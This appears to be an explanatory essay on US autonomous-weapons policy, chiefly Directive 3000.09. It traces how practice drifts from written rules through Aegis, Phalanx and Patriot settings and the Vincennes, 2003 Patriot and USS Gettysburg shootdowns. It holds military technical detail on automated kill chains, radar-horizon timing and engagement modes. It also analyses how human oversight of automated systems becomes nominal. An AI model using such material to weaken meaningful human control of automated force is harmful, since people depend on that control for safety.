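# How military practice with autonomous weapons has drifted from written policy, and what that predicts for limits AI companies set themselves

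## What autonomy policies say and how practice can part from them

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Weapons with part of this ability have been in service since 1943. Governments began writing policies for them much later. The Defense Department issued its own, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. Such policies are mostly self-imposed limits, meaning the body they restrict also writes, interprets and enforces them. AI companies have since set the same kind of limits on their own models. In both settings, practice can differ from the written policy, and it is often hard to tell whether practice has changed or outsiders misread the policy from the start.

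The CBU-105, a bomb that US aircraft dropped during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, complies with the Defense Department's 2012 directive but acts more independently than its "semi-autonomous" label suggests. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The CBU-105 steers itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle without a person choosing which one. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the think tank CNAS, explains that the department counts weapons of this type as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. The bomb entered service in 1999, and the officials who later wrote the directive chose a definition that it fits.

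### The steps of an attack

Officers call the steps from first sensor contact to strike the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. Dividing it into six steps is enough to follow most arguments about autonomy, and engineers have automated each step in at least one weapon.

| Step | What happens | An example of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up an object | The Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo of 1943 located submarines with hydrophones |
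| Identify | Someone or something classifies the object | LOCAAS, an American loitering munition, matched sensor readings against a library of approved targets |
| Select | One object among several becomes the target | Each CBU-105 warhead picks a vehicle |
| Decide | The attack goes ahead or does not | Patriot air defence batteries, in automatic mode, engage unless an operator overrides them |
| Release | The weapon fires | CAPTOR, a seabed mine of 1979, launched a torpedo when its sonar matched a hostile submarine |
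| Abort | The attack stops | Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish in the intended time must break off or seek operator input |

(A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys it by crashing into it.)

A military can automate one step of an attack without automating the next. SAGE, the American air defence network of the late 1950s, turned radar returns into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach an intruder, but at first people gave the order to attack. Software now known as decision-support systems automates the same early steps, proposing targets or plans without releasing any weapon. A heat-seeking missile automates the later steps, after a pilot has picked the target. CNAS distinguishes the two main American categories by the order of events. A person chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon before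 activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it.

Most public debate uses looser terms, which describe a person as in, on or out of the loop. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts weapons by what the operator still does. A person in the loop approves each attack. A person on the loop watches while the weapon detects and fires, and can veto, often only within a short time. A person out of the loop takes no part after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these terms with the Pentagon's three classes: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. The pairing is rough, because the CBU-105 counts as semi-autonomous, and so as "in the loop", although the aircrew approves one attack on a group of targets and the warheads then make up to 40 separate attacks.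 The loop terms also don't specify how much time or information the person has.

### Rules of different force

The policy on a weapon is usually set out in several documents that bind in different ways. A directive is an order from the head of a ministry to the ministry. It governs what staff may develop, buy and field, and the office that issued it can amend it. Congress has not made Directive 3000.09 law, but it now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change within 30 days and about waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

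Doctrine is published guidance on how forces fight, and commanders use judgement in applying it. Rules of engagement are orders for a particular operation that fix what a soldier or pilot must do before opening fire. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* describes how such rules were set for an operation over northern Iraq in the early 1990s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued guidelines, and the operation's commander turned them into rules that were deliberately strict because aircraft from many nations shared the airspace.

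In a legal weapons review, lawyers assess whether the law of war forbids a weapon, either outright or in its expected uses, before it enters service. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must hold such reviews, and the United States, which has not joined, holds them under its own policy. A weapon that fails the review cannot enter service, but approval leaves open most of what a commander may later do with it.

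The last level is the weapon's own operating settings and procedures, which can matter more than anything above them. The American defence company Anduril makes the Altius, a drone that can run a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In 2023, however, Anduril's chief executive described a procedure in which the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites this as one of several cases in which only policy and procedure limit a weapon to semi-autonomous use. Changing a procedure or a software setting may be enough to loosen such a limit, without a new weapon or any change to the directive, the doctrine or the legal review.

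### Drift, its three forms, and open revision

Drift is a growing gap between the wording or accepted meaning of a written rule and how fielded systems behave, when no one has openly decided to change the rule.

One form of drift is lag, in which the text stays the same while systems gain abilities that its drafters did not foresee. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons but does not cover other systems. Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, promotes what it calls agentic warfare, in which software agents plan and carry out multi-step actions and present courses of action to a commander. Just Security finds it unclear where such software would fall under the directive. If the software came to determine which targets a commander sees, much of the choice of targets would fall outside the directive's definitions, even though they would still describe weapons correctly.

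Reinterpretation also leaves the wording unchanged, but officials read it to permit more. The phrase "specific target group" can be stretched in this way. The Pentagon's examples of it are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. An officer who decides that the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one across the area has kept to the phrase, but has also moved towards a weapon that searches an area for anything resembling a tank.

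In nominal review, the required human step still takes place but no longer checks much. Bode warns that a person placed at the end of a largely automated process may supply only the "nominal appearance" of control. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which grows under the stress and time pressure of combat. The person may also know too little about the situation at that moment to judge it, a worry Bode raises in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*. Nominal review is awkward for rule-writers because the paperwork is still in order, including an approval with a name and time on it.

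Open revision, a public change to the rule itself, differs from all three. The White House ordered one in 2026, when it gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. An open revision can loosen a limit further than years of drift would, but legislators, allies and critics can see it happen and object.

### What would show drift, and what would show a misreading

Showing that practice has drifted from a rule requires the rule's wording on a given date, evidence of how its drafters or later officials interpreted it, and a record of how forces then used the weapon. What a weapon can do is weak evidence of how forces use it, and advertising is weaker still. Just Security notes that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The practice must also have changed after the rule took effect, so a weapon that was already doing the same thing by then, such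 as the CBU-105, is not an example of drift.

Each form of drift leaves different evidence. Evidence of lag would include an ability the drafters did not have in mind and occasions when officials could have updated the text but didn't. Reinterpretation should appear as two official readings of the same words, some years apart. Evidence of nominal review would come from routine records of how many seconds operators spend on a decision, how often they refuse, and what is on the screen when they approve.

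Some policies that the public takes for prohibitions were permissive all along. US policy is the standard example. The Congressional Research Service notes that it does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. CNAS says that, contrary to a related belief, the directive does not require every weapon with autonomous functions to have a person in or on the loop throughout the attack. It sets up a process in which senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy. If they approved a weapon with nobody in the loop, many newspaper readers would be surprised, but the decision would be consistent with the written policy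 and so would not count as drift.

Specialists also read the directive differently. Just Security holds that, on a natural reading, it means the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. This is compatible with the Congressional Research Service's account if it means only that no such weapon has been approved so far, but not if it means that the directive rules them out. In that case, the first such weapon would breach the directive on Just Security's reading but be permitted on the Congressional Research Service's. Official statements can settle some of these disputes. If a ministry has assured its parliament that a person will approve every strike, that becomes the accepted meaning of its rule, even where the wording would have allowed more.

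Scholars of public policy have also found drift hard to prove. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) observe in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that claims of drift require strong evidence because they rest on inaction that is hard to see. Rocco and Thurston complain in *From Metaphors to Measures* that researchers have lacked clear indicators for telling one kind of gradual change from another.

Some limits on autonomous weapons have held. LOCAAS passed its tests in the years after the 1991 Gulf War. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any target that matched its library. The Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially on longer searches over wider areas. A data link to an operator would have reduced the risk but added cost and new vulnerabilities.

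### Three accounts of why rule and practice part

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Two years of inquiries found no single culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the disaster to "practical drift", a slow, steady loosening of practice from written procedure. He concluded that everyone had behaved much as theory would predict.

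*Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) presents Snook's model of practical drift to safety managers as a cycle. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on every other. On most days units depend on each other far less, and the rules seem excessive. People adjust them to get work done, and each uneventful day reinforces the adjustment. Meanwhile, each group assumes that the others still follow the original rules. Then a rare event makes the units depend closely on one another again, and their different versions of the rules conflict. Managers respond by tightening the rules, which sets up the next cycle because tighter rules leave more room for practice to depart from them.

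Leveson and colleagues analysed the same shootdown independently and spread the fault more widely. A written order required fighters to sweep the zone before any allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawks went in first under an official exception, made because they flew there so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The helicopter crews also stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone, which the operation's commander knew and understood to be a safety measure. Briefings had simplified the rules of engagement for the fighter crews, and the lead pilot fired without waiting for the approval the rules required. Some of this is practical drift as Snook describes it, but some is a decision that superiors made and failed to pass on. A search for drift therefore has to cover exceptions and briefings as well as habits in the field.

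Jacob Hacker, a political scientist studying the American welfare state, defined policy drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) as change in the operation or effect of a policy without significant change in its structure. His usage is narrower than the general sense of drift and close to lag. The standard example, from *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015), is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts. *Drift and conversion* also describes "conversion", in which people use a rule for purposes beyond its original intent, as employers did when they persuaded courts to apply the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to labour unions. Conversion is similar to reinterpretation. Drift in Hacker's sense can be accidental, but it can also be a strategy, because people who like the direction of events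 need only block an update to the policy.

Hacker's scheme predicts which kind of change to expect from two features of a policy.

| | Hard to turn to new ends from within | Easy to turn to new ends from within |
|---|---|---|
| Formal change is hard | Drift | Conversion |
| Formal change is easy | Layering (a new policy beside the old one) | Revision |

Hacker was writing about pensions and health insurance, so applying his framework to weapons is an inference. Under that framework, we would expect a defence ministry to openly revise a directive that has elastic terms and that the ministry can rewrite itself. Reinterpretation becomes more likely as publicity or Congress makes revision harder. A precisely worded treaty that many states could amend only by consensus would go out of date.

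Snook and Hacker both describe practice moving away from an existing rule. Ingvild Bode doubts that the rule comes first. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argued that using such weapons can itself set standards of what is appropriate, and that theories of norms had paid too much attention to deliberation. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite an example from the security scholar Herbert Lin, in which the practice of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War undermined agreed norms. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) criticises the habit of treating autonomous weapons as a future problem, when autonomous technologies already in service have shaped how states think about human control. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) separates legal norms, which states write down,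 from social norms, which are often implicit and seldom discussed. States agree in public that humans must keep control, but on this account they have been settling since the 1960s how much control is enough, through the air defence systems they build and operate.

The origin of the American directive fits the argument fairly well. CNAS reports that by 2009 weapon designers were asking the Pentagon how far they could go with autonomy. Homing torpedoes, guided missiles and automatic air defences had been entering service for decades, and the directive's 2012 categories accommodated them all. But the same facts also fit a simpler explanation, that officials looked at the old weapons, judged them safe and said so. To decide between the two, we would need to know whether the drafters ever seriously considered a definition that would have excluded a weapon already in service.

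The three accounts differ most usefully on what happens when someone tightens a rule. Snook expects more drift, because a stricter rule suits daily work less well. In Hacker's scheme, exact wording makes a rule harder to reinterpret, so the main danger is that it falls behind changing conditions. Bode's argument implies that the new wording will allow whatever weapons militaries already operate. If so, comparing the text with practice will reveal very little wrong, however far practice has moved.

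## Warships that fire automatically, from Phalanx to the Red Sea

In 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles that flew low over the water. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) links the sinking to the development of Phalanx, an automatic gun that entered American service in 1980 as a ship's last defence against such missiles. A similar Soviet gun, the AK-630M, entered service in 1979, the year the Dutch navy first tested its own, the Goalkeeper. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) dates the start of work on the Soviet gun to 1963, so the loss of the *Eilat* cannot fully explain why navies developed these guns.

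A ship's crew has little time to respond to a low-flying missile because radar cannot detect it far beyond the horizon. The maximum detection distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, this is 27.6 km. A missile travelling at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 700 m/s covers it in 39 seconds. A gun is typically effective within 1.5 km, which the missile covers in 5 seconds at the slower speed and 2 at the faster.

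These are best cases, because they assume that the radar picks up the missile as soon as it clears the horizon and that only one is coming. If a captain takes 20 seconds to decide, the faster missile covers 14 km, about half the distance. That still leaves time for a person to approve the launch of a long-range interceptor, if the crew is alert and the target is clearly hostile. But 2 seconds is too short for anyone to weigh whether a burst of gunfire is justified and then approve it. The US Navy has divided decisions between crews and machines largely along this line.

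### From radar contact to firing

Phalanx puts two radars, a computer and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on one mount. The first radar searches the sky and sea around the ship. When it finds an object, the computer checks whether the object's speed and course make it a threat to the ship. The second radar then tracks the object, and the computer aims the gun ahead of it and fires. The radar also follows the outgoing rounds, so the computer can correct its aim during the burst. In automatic mode all of this happens without an order, although a sailor can stop it. In manual mode a sailor has to give the order to fire. (Britain's defence ministry calls the gun automated, not autonomous.)

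Goalkeeper works in much the same way. Watts and Bode list its range as 2 km, its rate of fire as 4,200 rounds a minute and its response time as 5 to 6 seconds. A missile flying at 700 m/s travels 3.5 to 4.2 km in that time, about twice the gun's range, so Goalkeeper has to start responding before the missile is within range.

The Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy fits to aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, is software that links a ship's radars, electronic sensors and short-range weapons. It combines the sensor data into one track for each object, compares the track with criteria the crew has loaded, and selects a weapon. Depending on the settings, it then either recommends firing to an operator or fires automatically.

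American cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis, which defends a much larger area with missiles. Christi Montgomery, a US Navy commander, describes how it works in *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a Naval War College paper. The main radar can follow more than 100 objects at once. Aegis turns each radar return into a track and classifies it by position, course, speed, altitude, type and response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If a track looks hostile, Aegis works out how to hit it, picks a weapon and can launch without human intervention.

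The classification depends on if-then rules that operators type into the system. The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements, though they have little to do with doctrine in the sense of published guidance. For example, a rule might make Aegis label as hostile any aircraft that approaches from a given direction above a given speed and does not answer the IFF query.

### Who sets the limits on an Aegis ship

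Aegis has several settings that automate successive steps of an attack. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares these settings with those of Patriot, the US Army's land-based air defence system.

| Aegis setting | What the system does | What the crew does | Patriot equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks objects | Labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile | Manual identification |
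| IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Sends IFF queries, labels tracks and clears false ones from the screen | Decides whether to engage | Automatic identification |
| Auto SM (for Standard Missile) | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Orders each engagement | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets set parameters | Can halt the engagement | Automatic engagement |

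In Auto-Special, Aegis is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's later definition. In the other settings, a person still orders each attack. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, explains that commanders mix these settings, allowing more automation against one expected threat and requiring human approval for another.

The crew writes the doctrine statements before a deployment, using what the Navy knows about the weapons and aircraft in the region, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. In Auto-Special, the crew may therefore decide what counts as a target weeks before one appears, and the person watching the screen can only stop an attack that those decisions trigger.

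The Navy seldom lets Aegis fire automatically. Montgomery reports that it deliberately requires human action before firing, through both the doctrine statements and the Fire Inhibit Switch, a physical switch with a key, which disables the missile launchers. Operators Montgomery interviewed gave two reasons. They regarded the decision to kill as the captain's responsibility. They also distrusted the system, because radar sometimes shows objects that aren't there or misses ones that are, and because they didn't fully understand how the doctrine statements would interact. Better software could remove the second reason without affecting the first, which matters for how long the limit will last.

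### The rule before the directive

For most of this period, the United States had no general policy on autonomy in weapons from which practice could drift. Crews worked under rules of engagement, airspace orders and technical manuals written for particular weapons. The closest thing to a general rule was a requirement for "positive human control" over automated air and missile defence. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that this requirement had been in force for roughly 20 years, which would place its start in the late 1990s, well after Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot entered service.

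John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that nobody ever clearly defined positive human control and that it had little effect on how the military built or used these systems. Officials confidently said they met the requirement even when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Such a rule is almost impossible to break because it allows nominal review from the start. A weak operator role under it would therefore be evidence of a permissive rule, not of drift.

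Under the 2012 directive, operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases were exempt from special senior review. Phalanx had by then been in service for 32 years, which supports Bode's argument that practice comes first and written rules follow. But naval practice was narrower than the exemption. Navies had made it normal for a machine to fire at incoming missiles when a person would be too slow. Aboard Aegis ships, the US Navy had also made it normal for a captain to approve each shot. The exemption allowed the first custom, but the Pentagon did not make the second a general requirement.

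### The Vincennes, 1988

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet for an hour, but the captain had decided not to engage it, and the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The Navy then changed the rules of engagement for the region to give captains more freedom to use force.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airlines and the Iranian military used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. By their own account they sent warnings, but they got no reply, probably because the pilots were not listening on those channels. Sailors in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks targets and controls the ship's weapons, told the captain that the aircraft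 was descending towards them, when it was actually climbing. According to Bode and Watts, the decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar. Two missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people aboard.

The captain gave the order to fire; Aegis did not choose this target. The official investigation found that the system had supplied accurate data, including the aircraft's rising altitude, and that stress was probably a factor in the crew's mistakes. Congress and the Navy also blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread whatever does not fit. The nearby frigate USS *Sides* did not have Aegis but had the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

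*Machine Failing*, a later study of how software contributes to military accidents, reviews evidence that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, which *Sides* was using for the same aircraft. Aegis also gave 4474 to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Sailors who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have got figures for a descending plane. The screens also lacked any indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for adding one, but the 153-page official report does not mention RCA.

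Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as bias against automation, in which people disregarded a correct machine. That holds if the crew misread the display. But if the track-number account is correct, the crew trusted the system's data, which was for the wrong aircraft. Either way, a person made the decision, so the Navy had kept its limit, but the limit did not protect the passengers. The Navy spent seven years researching such errors and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays.

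### Patriot, from forbidden mode to default

In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered building one air defence system for both the Army and the Navy, but concluded that "complete commonality was not practical". The two resulting systems, Patriot and Aegis, can do much the same things, but the Army and the Navy taught their crews to use them very differently.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected during a nuclear attack would have been hostile. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. In early studies, Hawley and other researchers found that Patriot's targeting rules were "brittle", meaning they failed in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

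The Army had upgraded Patriot to engage Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to manage each interception, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the Gulf War of 1991. Officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put its success rate below 9%, according to Bode and Watts. The Army believed the higher figures, and over the following decade it cut the training and experience of Patriot crews. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

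The written guidance and the practice had both reversed within 18 years. Whether this counts as drift depends on when the Army changed the guidance, because crews who relied on the automatic mode in 2003 were doing what the manual said. The reversal resembles the cycle Snook described, in which each uneventful day makes a precaution look unnecessary. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but no one died. Hawley warned the Army in a 1992 paper and "got nowhere".

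Three incidents followed during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

- In late March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both airmen died.
- On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy system and fired at the battery. Nobody was hurt.
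- On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The last of these happened under a new safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired, and the missile's seeker found the F/A-18. The officer either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in, and so set off a launch by using the step that commanders had added as a human check.

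Accounts differ on which mode Patriot was in. Bode and Watts say that the Army ran it in automatic mode in both wars, while Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents it was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley's account makes clear that Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the F/A-18. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, which fits the semi-automatic version better. If so, a person mistakenly approved the shot at the Tornado, while the system fired on the F/A-18 automatically.

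The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005. It faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software, and said that the IFF equipment performed poorly. Exercises had already revealed this last problem, and the board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The setting also made mistakes more likely, because in the first 30 days of the war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order on 2 April. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both fatal cases had done what the Army trained them to do. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode it is in.

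After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in a war, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that permission, so the order largely removed Patriot from the war. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place after 14 years, longer than Snook's cycle would suggest. One likely reason is that the Air Force, whose pilots were at risk, was enforcing the limit on the Army, a kind of enforcement that self-imposed limits lack. The limit also weakened the Army's defence against ballistic missiles, and the Army was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

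### Has the operator's role become meaningless?

Bode and Watts use these cases to argue that human control over air defence has, in some situations, become "meaningless". They catalogued 28 air defence systems from public sources and studied four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. The four were Aegis, Patriot, the Buk that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and the Tor-M1 that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020, killing 176.

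They describe two ways that human control loses meaning. An operator may be unable to deliberate because the system is too fast and complex and leaves them a small but very difficult job. Several of the close-range systems in the catalogue respond within about six seconds in automatic mode. Control has also come to mean less over time, as each upgrade has moved another task from people to software. For control to be meaningful, they say, an operator must understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question its recommendations. The Tor-M1 crew in Tehran apparently did not know enough about the situation. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, no full picture of civilian air traffic and no working link to their superiors.

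The argument is strongest for close-range guns in automatic mode, because the two-second veto window described above gives an operator almost no chance to judge a target. For the same reason, a parliament learns very little from an assurance that "a human can always abort".

The catalogue supports the broader claim less well. It lists what systems can do, not how crews use them. Watts and Bode acknowledge that much of the information is secret, vague or contradictory, and that they do not know the crews' rules of engagement. A six-second response time is how fast a system can react in automatic mode, which many crews may rarely use. The four detailed cases are all disasters. Showing that operators seldom exercise judgement would also require knowing how often they stopped a wrong shot, and armed forces do not publish those figures. The *Vincennes* is also an awkward example, because the captain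 of the *Sides* looked at the same data and made the right decision.

The US Navy's record is the best evidence that an organisation can slow the general trend Bode and Watts see towards a smaller human role. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy trained sailors to doubt their equipment. A 1991 Navy manual warned that IFF might be malfunctioning and told crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact if they could. Several qualified people help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The Army, by contrast, trained Patriot crews through what critics called rote drills and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Aegis and Patriot have nearly the same settings, so the machines cannot account for the difference.

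A second reply is that a fully manual defence would fail. Montgomery illustrates this with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS *Nitze*, which is sailing near a Chinese-held reef with the Fire Inhibit Switch off, as peacetime procedure requires. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship. The story shows how the limit could leave a ship undefended, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is, because the attack is invented. The *Stark* is better evidence because its crew did hold fire for too long.

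Davidovic argues more generally that testing should determine whether a person improves a weapon's accuracy. If a defensive system makes fewer mistakes without a person in the loop, safety is no reason to put one there. Davidovic's account of testing also unexpectedly supports Bode and Watts. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when operators reject correct recommendations, the developers change the screen or the training until the operators accept them. As this succeeds, the operator's approval becomes less of an independent check.

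The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Bode and Watts want people to exercise judgement at the moment of each attack. Their critics point to earlier judgement, when a captain chooses the settings and the crew writes the rules for what counts as a threat. Earlier judgement can be careful and well informed, but it requires people to foresee what will appear on the radar. On 3 July 1988, an airliner appeared on the radar just after taking off from a military airfield during a gunfight.

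### The Red Sea

From October 2023 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. By the end of 2024 they had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart cited in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They had not struck an American warship. In January 2024 one cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in about five seconds.

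The long campaign showed that these defences could work against repeated real attacks. It does not settle the argument over manual defence, because public accounts do not include the settings each ship used.

The most serious American mistake came on the night of 21–22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet and fell into the sea. *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the ship carried the latest version of Aegis.

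The Navy published its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed account of it. *Gettysburg* was responsible for the carrier group's air defence but had sailed with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment was also malfunctioning, and the sailors on watch did not know it. They believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The system showed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew identified the first as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

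A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes later.

Investigators blamed the captain, finding that "the decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available. But they also found that the captain had little grasp of the situation by then and that the crew were unable to help. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists the causes as too little joint training, the crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention the faulty equipment.

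After 36 years and a war, the Navy still preferred to have humans decide, at least on this ship, and the captain's approval was more than a formality. The investigators thought a careful person in that position could have avoided the mistake. But the captain depended on the machine's labels. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis had the right altitude and the crew reported the wrong one. On *Gettysburg*, the equipment failed to identify friendly aircraft, and the crew did not know it was failing. The captain still decided whether to fire, but it had become very hard to check the identification independently in the time available.

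The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. A Navy official told reporters the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems, and another said it had begun 15 training initiatives. Those measures give captains better information and make them better able to use it. The public version of the report omits the names, the punishments and many of the conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Navy also changed the procedure for approving a shot.

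## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then the US deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. The 15-page directive covers a weapon from design to use in combat. Much of it deals with which weapons need extra approval and who has to give it. Kathleen Hicks, who later held Carter's post, approved a 24-page replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023.

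### What the 2012 text requires

Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule covers design and does not specify when people use their judgement, how long they take, or whether they look at each target. A separate clause on conduct requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The glossary does not define "appropriate".

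The directive has three classes of weapon: autonomous, human-supervised autonomous (renamed "operator-supervised" in 2023) and semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target, provided a person keeps control over which targets or groups of targets it attacks. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous, but their crews must follow tactics that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A weapon's class therefore depends on its intended use and its crew's procedures as well as its hardware, and the same missile could change class if its crew fired it differently. Regional commanders must ensure that this doesn't happen without specific approval.

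The rules exempt three kinds of weapon from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming it. The third is supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship or vehicle, or a staffed base, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These weapons may not select humans as targets. The third exemption matters most because it is the only one that lets an autonomous weapon shoot without senior approval. Phalanx and the automatic mode of Aegis fit it closely.

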